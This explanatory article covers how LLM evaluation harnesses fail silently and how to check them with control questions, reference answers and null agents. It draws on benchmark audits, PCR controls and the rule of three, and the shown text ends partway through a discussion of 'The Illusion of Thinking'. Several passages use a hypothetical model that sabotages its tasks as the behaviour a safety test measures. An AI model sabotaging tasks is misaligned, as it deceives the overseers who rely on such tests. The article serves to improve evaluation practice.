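# Checking an LLM evaluation with control questions and degenerate-answer tests before trusting its result

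## What an LLM evaluation consists of, and how it can fail without an error

An evaluation of a large language model (LLM) tests the model on a set of questions or tasks, scores its replies, and averages the scores to get the reported result. Companies use such results to choose between models, and safety teams use them to judge whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. The evaluation instrument consists of the items (the individual questions or tasks), the prompts, the generation settings, the step that finds the answer in the model's text, the scorer, and the rule for averaging. If the instrument breaks, it can still produce a plausible number.

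Much of an LLM evaluation is software. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the benchmark, which fixes the tasks, the data and the standard of correctness, from the harness, the program that sends the items to a model, collects the outputs and scores them. A faulty harness can produce wrong results even when the benchmark is sound. Zhao and colleagues sorted 16,560 issues that users had reported for 57 harnesses, and in 8.3% of the issues the code ran to the end and produced a wrong result. The share was 25.9% among issues with the scoring stage. These figures probably understate the problem, because users report only the faults they notice, and a fault can look like a small shift in a score.

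### One question on its way to a score

Take an invented multiple-choice item: "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere? A. Oxygen. B. Nitrogen. C. Carbon dioxide. D. Argon." The correct answer is B. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write the path from such items to a score as a set of nested functions:

score = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

An LLM evaluation consists, in order, of a dataset (D), a prompt (P), a procedure that runs the model m (I), the extraction and scoring of answers (E), and aggregation (A). Changing any of these five parts can change the score even if the model stays the same. Berriche and colleagues audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks, with 48,662 questions and ten models, and found at least two kinds of fault in every benchmark. They did not test whether the fault rates hold in other fields, but most of the faults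 below are mechanical and unrelated to cybersecurity.

An evaluation starts with a stored item, a line in a file that holds the question, the options and the answer key. If the key is C by mistake, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and no program reports an error. Berriche and colleagues looked for wrong keys by flagging questions on which most models disagreed with the key. An automated verifier then checked 998 of the flagged questions against search results, confirming 238 errors and finding 653 questions to be fine. Because the check covered only suspicious questions, these figures don't give the benchmarks' overall error rate.

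Next the harness inserts the item into a prompt template, a fixed text that contains an instruction about the answer's format and gaps for the question and options. The template for the CyberMetric benchmark contained a literal placeholder where the answer letter should go. Gemma-4 copied the placeholder into its reply, two other models returned mostly empty replies, and a fourth continued writing the instructions. All four gave valid responses once the auditors removed the placeholder.

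A chat model also needs a chat template, which wraps the prompt in the markers the developer used in training to show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. If the harness leaves the markers out, the model may treat the nitrogen question as the start of a document and continue it with a second quiz question. The harness will score that continuation like any other reply.

The model then produces text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) until it ends its reply, reaches a length limit or writes a stop string, a sequence at which the harness cuts it off. RedSage-Bench used the newline character as its stop string. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the first newline fell inside the reasoning, the harness stored an empty output, and the model scored zero. When Berriche and colleagues gave the model enough tokens to finish and removed the reasoning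 before looking for the answer, it scored 85.9%. Problems caused by a tight length limit can be harder to notice. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), generation limits cut off 65% of the replies on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 57% of those on the medical test MedQA, and the LLM grader graded the partial text anyway.

The harness then stores the raw output, which may not come from the model. SecEval allowed five tokens per answer, but the service that hosted GPT-5.4 accepted no limit below 16, so every request failed. The harness treated the error messages as answers and reported a score of 0.3%, because a few letters in the messages happened to match the answer key. With a limit of 16 tokens, the same model scored 81.4%. One remedy is to record how a reply ended separately from whether it was right. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) does this by logging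 why generation stopped, whether the parser found a final answer, and how long the reply was, all before anyone judges correctness.

Answer extraction finds the final answer in the raw output. If the model writes "A common guess is oxygen, but the answer is B," a rule that takes the first capital letter from A to D will extract A. The SECURE benchmark's extractor used a similar rule, and Primus-Merged, a model that tended to reply with explanations, scored 48 percentage points away from its peers. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) calls this pattern "right answer, wrong score" and recommends testing whether the parser returns the same value for awkward forms of one answer, such as "5/5" and "five".

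The scorer compares the extracted answer with the key. An exact-match rule that holds "B. Nitrogen" against "B" will give a correct answer no credit, and scorers also differ in what they compare in the first place. In 2023 users noticed that LLaMA-65B scored far lower on a public leaderboard than in its developers' paper, though both numbers carried the name MMLU. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to three implementations of the test, which also differed slightly in their prompts:

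| Implementation | What it compared | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | the model's probabilities for the four letters | 0.636 |
| HELM | the letter the model generated, against the key | 0.637 |
| EleutherAI harness (January 2023) | the model's probabilities for the full answers, letter and text | 0.488 |

All three ran without crashing, and each is a defensible way to score a multiple-choice test. The mistake was treating their scores as measurements of the same thing.

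The last step is averaging the scores. On one task of CTI-Bench, Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right. The benchmark left unreadable answers out of the denominator, so the reported accuracy was 100%. Dividing by all 1,000 gives 0.2%. Neither number is a good measure of the model, which reached 70.9% after the auditors standardized the pipeline.

### Positive and negative controls

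Laboratory instruments can also fail without an error, so laboratories run cases whose result they already know. A PCR test for the coronavirus copies genetic material from a swab many times and measures a fluorescent signal. A missing signal may mean there was no virus, but it may also mean the swab was empty or the extraction failed. Under the protocol of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), laboratories therefore also test each sample for RNase P, a human gene that any properly taken swab should contain. If the human gene is not detected, the laboratory must label the sample invalid rather than negative. In *COVID-19 PCR*, Pasqualotto and Seus (2023) examined 10,311 samples at a Brazilian hospital and found 252 in which the signal for the human gene was late or missing. The laboratory repeated the extraction for 103 of these, and 30 tested positive for the virus. Without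 the control, some of those patients could have received a negative result.

Detecting RNase P shows that the swab and the extraction worked, but not that the part of the test that detects the virus did. *Nucleic Acid-Based Diagnostic Tests for the Detection SARS-CoV-2* describes how laboratories check that part by running two more samples through the whole protocol with each batch, one known to contain the virus and one known to be free of it. The sample with the virus is a positive control, a case in which a working instrument must detect what it measures, and the virus-free sample is a negative control, in which it must detect nothing.

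Negative controls exposed a fault in the CDC's first COVID-19 test kit. Soon after the CDC shipped the kit in February 2020, state laboratories reported a signal in wells that held no virus. Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, filled most of a plate with water instead of a sample, and one component of the kit, N3, gave a false positive in 97% of those wells. Two of N3's ingredients were binding to each other and producing the signal without any virus. A reference batch of N3, made before the kits, had given false positives in only 0.5–2% of wells. Passing a control on one batch is therefore weak evidence that the next batch will pass, and the same applies to an LLM evaluation when the model, prompt template or token limit changes.

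One positive control in an LLM evaluation is a reference answer, an answer or solution known to be correct, which the evaluator feeds straight to the scorer. Another is a control question, also called a control probe, which has a known answer and which the model should get right if the instrument works. An example is "What is 2 + 2?", sent in the same format as the real items. For a negative control, the evaluator can give the scorer an empty reply or run a null agent, a program that does nothing or always returns the same output, to find out what score is possible without any ability. By running many controls, the evaluator can measure the scorer's sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it detects, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of non-cases it wrongly counts as cases.

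The standard methods paper on negative controls, *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010), adapted the laboratory practice to epidemiology, where researchers often cannot run an experiment and must look for hidden bias in observational data. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) restates the two conditions that a negative control has to meet in that framework. The control must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, so that any association indicates bias, and it must be open to the same sources of bias as the real comparison. The second condition is easier to miss in an LLM evaluation. For example, an empty reply that the evaluator sends directly to the scorer tests the scorer, but it cannot reveal a fault in the chat template because it never passed through the template.

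Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand what they will count as a null result. A null agent often scores above zero. For example, a program that always replies "B" will get about a quarter of the marks on four-option items if the correct letters are evenly spread. Positive controls have a counterpart in medical data research too. *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter from OHDSI, a network that analyses health records, uses "control hypotheses", research questions with known answers, to test whether a study design recovers those answers.

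### Terms for what goes wrong

Five terms cover most of the ways in which a reply and its score come apart.

| Term | Meaning | Example with the nitrogen item |
|---|---|---|
| Degenerate answer | an output that carries no information about the item: empty, cut off, repeated or constant | The reply is an empty string. |
| Format reflex | a reply to the form of the question and not to its content | The model replies "A" here and to every other four-option item. |
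| Engagement | the model received the task as intended and its output responds to the content | The reply weighs nitrogen against oxygen and settles on B. |
| Default score | the score an item receives when the harness obtained no usable answer | The extractor finds no letter, and the harness enters 0. |
| Fail open | to award credit when the thing measured is absent | The scorer marks an empty reply as correct. |

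"Format reflex" is a working label for what researchers call response bias or, for a preference among the options of a multiple-choice question, selection bias. In epidemiology, "selection bias" instead means a distortion in who enters a study.

Degenerate answers are easiest to miss when they are well formed. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) used LLMs as judges and required their verdicts in JSON. Some verdicts broke the format and were easy to count. Others were valid but empty JSON, which a check on the format alone does not detect.

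A default score can also make a broken judge look better than a working one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated loop that rewrote the prompt of an LLM judge and counted a version as better if its scores were closer to those of human raters. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text that the parser could not read, and the parser silently entered a 3 for every dimension. The human scores happened to be closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the original judge had given, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop selected the new prompt, a mistake that was caught by a human audit. A default of 0 is often safer, but if the evaluator expects a zero, as in a test of whether a model sabotages its task, a series of replies that the parser could not read will look like confirmation.

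The words "probe" and "control" have other meanings in two neighbouring fields. In interpretability research, a probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output, to find out what information they carry. A control probe in an evaluation is only a question and needs no access to the model's internals. "AI control" is research on how to use an AI system safely when nobody can rule out that it is working against its users, for example by monitoring it and restricting its permissions. Control questions are not part of the definition of AI control, but evaluations of AI control methods need them as much as other evaluations do.

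### The order of the checks

The checks run in the reverse order of the pipeline, starting with the scorer, which can be tested without running the model. The evaluator gives it reference answers, which must pass, and empty, constant and wrong answers, which must fail. If an LLM judge does part of the scoring, the evaluator tests it next with answers of known quality. Control questions go to the model last, through the same templates and limits as the real items. This order makes failures easier to trace. When a model fails "What is 2 + 2?" and nobody has tested the scorer, the fault could lie anywhere between the stored item and the average. Testing the scorer first narrows the search to the prompt, the settings, the extraction of unfamiliar replies and the model itself.

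Transcripts, the full records of what the model received and produced, come last because they take the most time to read. They are still necessary when every control has passed, because a model can answer a short control question correctly and then spend forty steps of a long task calling a tool that was never installed.

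## How much a score of zero proves

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether language models score differently on safety benchmarks when software wraps them in a longer procedure, such as one that splits a question among several calls to the model. One benchmark, BBQ, tests for social bias. Each item gives a short passage about two people, asks a question about them and offers three options, such as "Robert", "Margaret" and "Not answerable". If the passage doesn't settle the question, "Not answerable" is correct, and a model that names a person may be relying on a stereotype.

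A side experiment ran BBQ on four models through three frameworks for building AI agents: CrewAI, LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The models chose the "unknown" option 0% of the time in all three because they never saw the answer options. BBQ stores the options in a separate field from the question, and the code that loaded the data for the frameworks left that field out, so the models were answering an open question. The result looked like a dramatic increase in bias because the models had answered 96.8% of the ambiguous items correctly in the main study, when Gringras asked them directly.

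The side experiment also had a fault in answer extraction. On a multiple-choice test of facts about AI, the scores for CrewAI and the Agents SDK appeared to be 48 percentage points apart. When a reply was longer than a single letter, the extractor looked for any capital letter standing alone, so it recorded "I" as the answer to a reply that began "I can determine that". Replies averaged one character through CrewAI and 765 through the Agents SDK, so the fault affected the Agents SDK much more. Restricting the rule to the letters A to E cut the gap to 15 points, which Gringras attributes to formatting too.

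Gringras found both faults by reading the exact text the models had received and comparing pairs of raw outputs. A more sophisticated check, the specification curve, had missed the extraction fault. A specification curve repeats an analysis under many combinations of reasonable choices to see whether the result depends on any of them. Gringras's primary curve had 18 combinations, which varied the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable replies. All these choices come after extraction, so varying them can't reveal that the extractor stored the wrong letter. The main study's extractor accepted only letters that the benchmark offered as options, but the scorer for the frameworks lacked this safeguard. Both false findings had plausible explanations, and Gringras thinks they would have survived scrutiny by anyone who didn't read the raw prompts and replies.

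### What goes into a reported rate

Suppose an evaluation reports how often a model does something, such as answering correctly or sabotaging a task. The reported rate depends on five quantities:

observed rate = e(sp + f(1 − p)) + (1 − e)d

Here p is the true rate, the share of items on which the model shows the behavior being measured. The scorer has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f. The engaged share, e, is the share of items on which the model received the task as intended and gave a usable reply. All other items get the default score, d.

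The part inside the outer brackets comes from epidemiology, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it by splitting the positive results into true cases that the test detects (sp) and non-cases that it wrongly flags (f(1 − p)), then solves for p. An evaluator can correct a rate for an LLM judge's errors in the same way. An LLM evaluation needs the extra terms e and d because it often scores items that the model never properly attempted.

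Suppose a model sabotages 10% of its tasks, and the scorer detects 80% of the sabotage and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless tasks. The scorer then reports a sabotage rate of 0.08 + 0.018, or 9.8%. If the model engaged with only 90% of the tasks and the rest received a default score of 0, the reported rate is 8.8%.

Gringras's results show how the default score d can change a safety rate. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered through a procedure that split up the questions, the harness could not read 5.7% of its multiple-choice replies. Of the readable replies, 74.0% were safe. Counting the unreadable ones as unsafe sets d to 0 and lowers the safety rate to 0.943 × 74.0%, or 69.8%. For Gemini 3 Pro, one of the procedures lowered the safety rate by 1.6 points when unreadable replies counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points when Gringras left them out.

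The formula gives zero in several ways. In this table, f and d are both 0.

| How the zero arises | Values | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model never does the thing | p = 0 | A model that never sabotages a task |
| The model never received the task as intended | e = 0 | The BBQ prompts without answer options |
| The scorer recognises no true case | s = 0 | An exact-match rule that compares every "B" with "B. Nitrogen" |
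| Several partial losses meet a small sample | p = 5%, e = 20%, s = 50% | The expected rate is 0.5%, and 61% of runs with 100 items return zero |

Only the top row describes what evaluators usually mean by a score of zero. The case in the bottom row is the hardest to notice because every part of the evaluation works some of the time. An evaluator who read a few transcripts could easily pick ones in which the model engaged and the scorer was right.

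Many safety benchmarks count safe replies instead of unsafe ones, so the same problem appears as a perfect score. A harness that counts missing replies as safe will report 100% safety even if every request fails. In one experiment in Gringras's study, the extractor failed on ten of 2,200 multiple-choice replies, and the harness counted five of those ten as safe.

### How much 0 of 100 should change the odds

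Suppose a sabotage test with 100 items returns a score of 0, and, for simplicity, that the model's true sabotage rate is either 0% or 5%. If the test works perfectly, a model with a true rate of 0% always gets this score, while a model with a true rate of 5% gets it with probability 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The likelihood ratio is about 169, so the result should multiply the odds in favour of 0% by 169. Someone who started at even odds would end up 99.4% sure that the model never sabotages.

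Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the instrument returns zero whatever the model does. A model with a true rate of 5% can then score 0 of 100 because the instrument is broken, or by luck with a working instrument:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0059 = 0.0556

A model with a true rate of 0% still scores zero every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.0556, or about 18. Someone who began at even odds should now be 94.7% sure that the true rate is 0%. The same data now leave about nine times as much doubt as before.

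Adding items to the test barely helps. It shrinks the term for luck towards zero but leaves the 0.05 unchanged, so the likelihood ratio can never exceed 1/0.05, or 20.

| Items, all scored zero | Likelihood ratio if the instrument certainly works | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance that it always returns zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 13 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 169 | 18 |
| 200 | about 28,500 | 20 |
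| 1,000 | about 2 × 10²² | 20 |

The 5% chance of a fault is an assumption, and an evaluator can substitute another figure. The ceiling on the likelihood ratio is always 1 divided by the chance of a fault, so a 10% chance gives a ceiling of 10 and a 1% chance gives a ceiling of 100. Checking the instrument therefore strengthens the evidence more than adding items does. If control questions and scorer tests reduced the chance of a fault from 5% to 0.5%, the original 100 items would give a likelihood ratio of about 92, while 1,000 items on the unchecked instrument would give only 20.

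Extra agreement can even weaken the evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical Roman pot that came from either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. But 1% of pots come from makers who added the trace element that the test detects, and these pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they were made. Each of the first five positive results makes a British origin more likely, but each one after that makes it less likely, and the probability falls back towards 50%. A test with a 30% error rate should have returned some negatives by then, so the added trace element becomes the better explanation. The paper applies the same reasoning to police line-ups. If the chance of guilt starts at 50% and 1% of line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt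 to 95%.

In the sabotage example, the evidence levels off instead of falling because the scorer never produces a false positive, but most LLM judges do. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. Over 1,000 items, a model that never sabotages should get about ten false positives, and the chance of getting none is about 0.004%. With the same 5% chance of a broken instrument, the likelihood ratio now peaks at about 8, near 80 items, and falls back to about 1 by 1,000 items. So a long run of zeros from a judge with a known false-positive rate suggests that the judge did not run as it did when that rate was measured. The correction formula points to a similar problem, since a reported rate of zero and a false-positive rate of 1% give a true rate below zero. Edwards and colleagues explain that such impossible results can arise when researchers measured a test's error rates under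 conditions that don't carry over to the study.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue more generally in *Phantom Evidence* that the strength of a result depends mainly on how often it would appear if the claim were false. They discuss convincing outputs from generative AI, such as an image reconstructed from a person's brain activity that supposedly shows what the person was seeing, and propose measuring how often equally convincing outputs appear when the target is absent. A score of zero is used to claim that a behaviour is absent, so the evaluator has to do the reverse and count how often the instrument still returns zero on positive controls, where the behaviour is present.

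### Expected and surprising zeros

How likely a zero is to come from a broken instrument also depends on how likely a true zero was in the first place. Let q be the evaluator's probability, before the test, that the true rate is 0%. Using the same figures as above, the probability that the instrument is broken after 0 of 100 is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × (q + (1 − q) × 0.0059))

If the evaluator thought a true zero as likely as not (q = 50%), the result is about 9%. If a true zero seemed unlikely (q = 5%), the result is about 49%. It may be easier to see why by counting the zeros in 1,000 evaluations of each kind:

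| Source of the zero | Zero expected (q = 50%) | Zero surprising (q = 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Broken instrument | 50 | 50 |
| Working instrument, true rate 0% | 475 | 48 |
| Working instrument, true rate 5%, zero by luck | 3 | 5 |
| All zeros | 528 | 103 |

Each column has 50 broken instruments. An expected zero is less likely to be a fault only because its column has many more true zeros.

Evaluators tend to investigate a score of zero when it is surprising, as when a strong model fails 100 attempts out of 100. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. This is a practitioner's judgement without published counts. The guide also describes a low score caused mostly by faults in the evaluation. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench,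 which asks agents to reproduce published research results. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results were impossible to reproduce exactly. After the repairs, and with a less restrictive agent program, the score was 95%.

A developer has an obvious reason to investigate when its new model scores badly, but much less reason when a sabotage test returns the zero it hoped for. Suppose evaluators investigate nine in ten surprising zeros and one in ten expected ones (these rates are invented), and always find the fault when they look. If 50 broken instruments produced surprising zeros and another 50 produced expected ones, 5 of the first group and 45 of the second would go unnoticed.

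A surprising zero can also go unchecked if people already have an explanation for it. Gringras's earlier results made it very unlikely that models would never choose "unknown", but the study was about whether such software makes models less safe, and a drop to 0% looked like a striking example. It is safer to choose the checks before seeing the result and run them whatever the score. Under a similar rule in Anthropic's guide, its teams don't take a score at face value until someone has studied the evaluation in detail and read some transcripts.

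An expected score of zero needs more checking when a more serious decision depends on it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) covers how veterinary authorities decide that a herd or country is free of a disease. One approach it describes is to multiply the probability of a missed infection by the cost of its consequences. By that reasoning, a 9% chance that the evaluation is broken may be tolerable in a routine comparison of chatbots, but not in a test that decides whether a company releases a model.

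### The rates that a zero leaves open

Even with a working instrument, 0 of 100 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, the evaluator can ask which true rate would produce no cases in n items only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the rule of three, which medical researchers use to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had. A result of 0 of 100 is compatible with rates up to about 3%, and 0 of 1,000 with rates up to about 0.3%. The value 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so it shouldn't be reported as an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that when drug companies use the rule to assign frequencies,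 side effects that nobody observed can look more common than they are. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but first asks how thorough the methods for detecting side effects were. A trial that never asked patients about headaches will record no headaches. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection* gives a formula that takes this into account, in which an infected individual tests positive only as often as the test's sensitivity allows. If the test has no false positives, the chance of finding no cases becomes (1 − sp)^n, and the limit becomes 3/(ns). In an LLM evaluation the engaged share has the same effect, so with a default score of 0 the limit is

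3/(n × e × s)

When a model scores 0 out of 100 and the scorer detects 60% of cases, the true rate could still be as high as 5% if the model engaged with every item, or 10% if it engaged with only half. If the engagement rate multiplied by the scorer's detection rate is as low as 3%, the limit reaches 100%, so a score of zero doesn't rule out any true rate.

The same formula shows how many items a test needs. Veterinary authorities first choose a design prevalence, the level an infection would reach or exceed if present, and then calculate the chance that their sampling would miss an infection at that level. An evaluator who wants to rule out sabotage at a rate of 1%, using a scorer that detects 80% of cases, needs 3/(0.01 × 0.8), or 375 items with full engagement. According to Meletis and colleagues, such calculations usually assume no false positives, because officials follow up every positive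 result until they confirm or refute it. Evaluators can assume this too if they follow up every apparent case of sabotage in the same way.

The rule of three assumes that the items are independent. In an open-ended version of BBQ, where Gringras deliberately left out the answer options and an LLM judge scored the replies, the judge found nothing unsafe in 120 replies from Claude Opus 4.6. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 2.5% on the rate of unsafe replies. But the model had answered only 60 items, each under two procedures. If the two replies to an item always agreed, there would be only 60 independent observations, and the limit would be 5%. Running the same items ten more times would make the sample look larger, but the evaluator would learn little about other items. Shared faults are a worse problem, because a missing tool or too little memory can make every attempt fail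 for the same reason.

The limit for Opus also assumes that the judge detects every unsafe reply. Another model audited 30 of the BBQ judgements and found none that were too lenient, but by the rule of three, up to 10% of the judgements could still be too lenient. The audit was also a weak test of sensitivity, because the judge had marked fewer than 1% of the open-ended BBQ replies as unsafe. If those labels were roughly right, a random sample of 30 would probably contain no unsafe replies for the judge to miss. To test whether a judge detects unsafe replies, an evaluator has to include replies known to be unsafe.

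### Scores below chance

On a multiple-choice test, a score can be suspiciously low without being zero. A program that picks at random among four options gets about 25 of 100 items right, with a standard deviation of about 4. It will get 10 or fewer right less than once in a thousand runs. A score of 10% is therefore too low to attribute to random guessing, and something systematic must be lowering it.

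A score below chance may mean that the harness couldn't read many of the replies and entered 0 for them. If it could read only 40% of the replies and the model was guessing among four options, the score would be 0.4 × 25%, or 10%. The key may also be wrong, for example because someone numbered the options from 0 in the key and from 1 in the prompt. In that case the replies still carry information. On a two-option test with swapped labels, a score of 10% means that the model was right 90% of the time. Edwards and colleagues make a similar point about medical tests. A test that is positive less often in sick people than in healthy ones still carries information about who is sick, and the correction formula still works. Only a test that is positive equally often in both groups is useless. A model may also know the answers and avoid them, which would be a real finding, but the evaluator should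 rule out the mechanical causes first.

The 0% for "unknown" in Gringras's side experiment was also far below chance. With 50 items per configuration, a program choosing at random among three options would pick "unknown" about a third of the time, and its chance of never picking it is less than two in a billion. A model that strongly avoided the option could also score zero, so the figure alone didn't prove a fault, but it was a good reason to open a prompt and check whether the option was there.

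On free-text tasks, a score of zero isn't noticeably below chance, because random output almost never produces a working program or the correct six-digit number. A model that can't do the task and a harness that can't parse the answer both result in a zero, so the evaluator has to tell them apart by giving the scorer an answer known to be correct.

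## Check that correct answers pass the scorer

To test a scorer, the evaluator saves each item's reference answer as if a model had written it, then runs it through the same extraction and scoring code that will handle the real replies. Every reference answer should pass. Unless an LLM does the grading, the check takes little compute, so the evaluator has little reason to run it on only a sample. By the rule of three, even if all 100 reference answers in a sample pass, the scorer could still be rejecting 3% of correct answers.

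Models rarely reply with the bare answer, so the evaluator should write each reference answer in every form that a competent model might use. For a problem whose answer is 71, the cases could look like this:

| Form | Reply | Fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 71 | The extractor needs a set phrase before the answer |
| In a sentence | The answer is 71. | The extractor keeps the full stop as part of the number |
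| In LaTeX, a notation for mathematics | `\boxed{71}` | The extractor doesn't recognise the box |
| Equivalent value | 71.0 | The scorer compares text and not numbers |
| With trailing text | 71, then a line break and a new question | The extra text changes how the scorer reads the number |
| After long reasoning | Several paragraphs of working that mention 65 and 6, then 71 | The extractor takes the first number it finds |

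The harness cuts a model's text at stop strings and at the length limit before scoring it, so these replies have to go through the same cuts.

If the score is below 100%, the evaluator should find the reason for every miss. Most misses will come from faults in the code, and some from wrong answer keys. A few may be deliberate, because the evaluator wants to test whether the model follows a format. That is legitimate if the prompt states the format, but the score then measures format-following as well as knowledge.

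Every item needs a reference answer, produced by hand or with a program, to show that the item can be solved. The evaluator should also count the tokens in the longest reference answer, using the tokenizer of the model under test, and make sure that the answer fits within the output limit with room for reasoning.

### Why DROP marked correct numbers wrong

In 2023 Hugging Face added the DROP (Discrete Reasoning Over Paragraphs) test to its public ranking of open models. DROP gives a model an English passage and asks a question that requires a step such as counting or sorting. The main metric, F1, measures how much the words in the reply overlap with those in the reference answer. Most models scored below 10 out of 100, according to Hugging Face's post-mortem, *Open LLM Leaderboard*.

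The pattern of DROP scores looked wrong, whereas low scores alone could have meant that the test was hard. Hugging Face plotted each model's DROP score against its average on four other tests, expecting better models to score higher on both. Only a few models followed that trend, and all the others scored below 10 whatever their average.

One fault was in the way the scorer cleaned up text before comparing it. Suppose the correct answer was 10. A model would write "10", leave a blank line and begin a new passage about a census, imitating the layout of the examples in its prompt. The scorer then went through these steps:

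1. It split the reply into words at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars. A line break is none of these, so "10", the line breaks and "Passage:" stayed together as one word.
2. It removed the punctuation, in this case the colon.
3. It rewrote every word that it could read as a number in decimal form. The reference answer "10" became "10.0", but the "10" in the reply was still attached to "Passage" and didn't change.
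4. It turned the line breaks into spaces, which separated "10" from "Passage" too late for the previous step.
5. It compared the two sets of words. The reply contained "10" and the reference answer contained "10.0", so they had no word in common and the reply scored zero.

The other fault was the stop string. The harness ended each reply at the first full stop, even if it was a decimal point, so a model about to write "12.25" had its reply cut to "12". Hugging Face and a team from Zeno, which makes tools for exploring model outputs, looked closely at five models and found that none had got any decimal answers right.

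The stop string also lowered the scores of models that copied the layout of the examples. These models gave an answer and then kept writing the next passage until they reached a full stop, and the extra words reduced their F1. For example, a correct one-word answer followed by nine other words has a precision of 0.1, because one word in ten matches, and a recall of 1, because the whole reference answer is present. Its F1 is 2 × 0.1 × 1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 0.18.

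Testing this scorer with only the bare reference answers would have revealed neither fault, because "10" matches "10" after both become "10.0", and "12.25" matches itself. The first fault appears only when text follows the number after a line break, and the second only when the test applies the stop string. One line of code that searches the reference answers for a stop string would also have revealed the second fault.

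Hugging Face tried to repair the stored replies by cutting each at its first line break and scoring it again. The new scores correlated well with the other tests. But Hugging Face couldn't restore the missing digits of the decimals, and it estimated that it would have to rerun more than half of the examples. The previous full update had taken eight years of GPU time, much of it for DROP, so Hugging Face removed DROP from the ranking. The harness had followed the official DROP code very closely, so this check is necessary even when using a benchmark's official scorer.

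### Re-scoring 3,751 models on mathematics

A later version of the ranking had similar trouble with a mathematics test of 1,324 hard problems. The prompt gave five worked examples, each ending with the answer inside a fixed sentence, and the scorer looked for that sentence, converted the answer into a symbolic expression and compared it with the key. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) lists correct answers that failed at each of these steps. They make good test cases for anyone's mathematics scorer:

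| Step | Answer | Old scorer's result |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | "Concluding he has `\boxed{5}` cars" | No answer found |
| Extraction | "So it's `\frac{1}{9}`" | No answer found |
| Conversion | 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0, in the required sentence | 0 |
| Conversion | 100% | No answer found |
| Comparison | 1/3 against 0.333333 | Not equal |
| Comparison | k = 1 against 1 | Not equal |

In February 2025 Hugging Face replaced the scorer with Math-Verify and scored all 3,751 models again. On average, a model was credited with solving 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 percentage points, but the gains varied widely. Scores for the Qwen models more than doubled, and those for the DeepSeek models almost tripled because they usually put their answers in a LaTeX box, which the old scorer couldn't read. The top 20 in mathematics changed almost completely, and some models rose 200 places or more in the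 overall ranking.

In July 2024, a leaderboard user had already pointed out in *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score* (invalid-access, 2024) that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored only 2.72 on the test, and another user suspected a parsing error. Running the scorer on boxed reference answers would have shown whether parsing was at fault, without running any model.

Hugging Face wanted to know how good the models were at mathematics, and for that purpose a correct answer is still correct when it doesn't follow the format the models were shown. An evaluator who also cares about following the format, which the old scorer required, can report it separately. A more tolerant scorer may start to accept wrong answers, so it also needs the tests in the next section.

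### Which zeros survive in "The Illusion of Thinking"

The best-known dispute about scores of zero began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). In it, researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, fail completely once a puzzle gets big enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and the dispute has mostly been about two of them.

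In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The models had 64,000 tokens and 25 attempts at each size. A simulator checked the list of moves, and one illegal move failed the whole attempt.

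All the reasoning models did worse as the puzzles grew, until their accuracy reached zero. On Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight or nine disks. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

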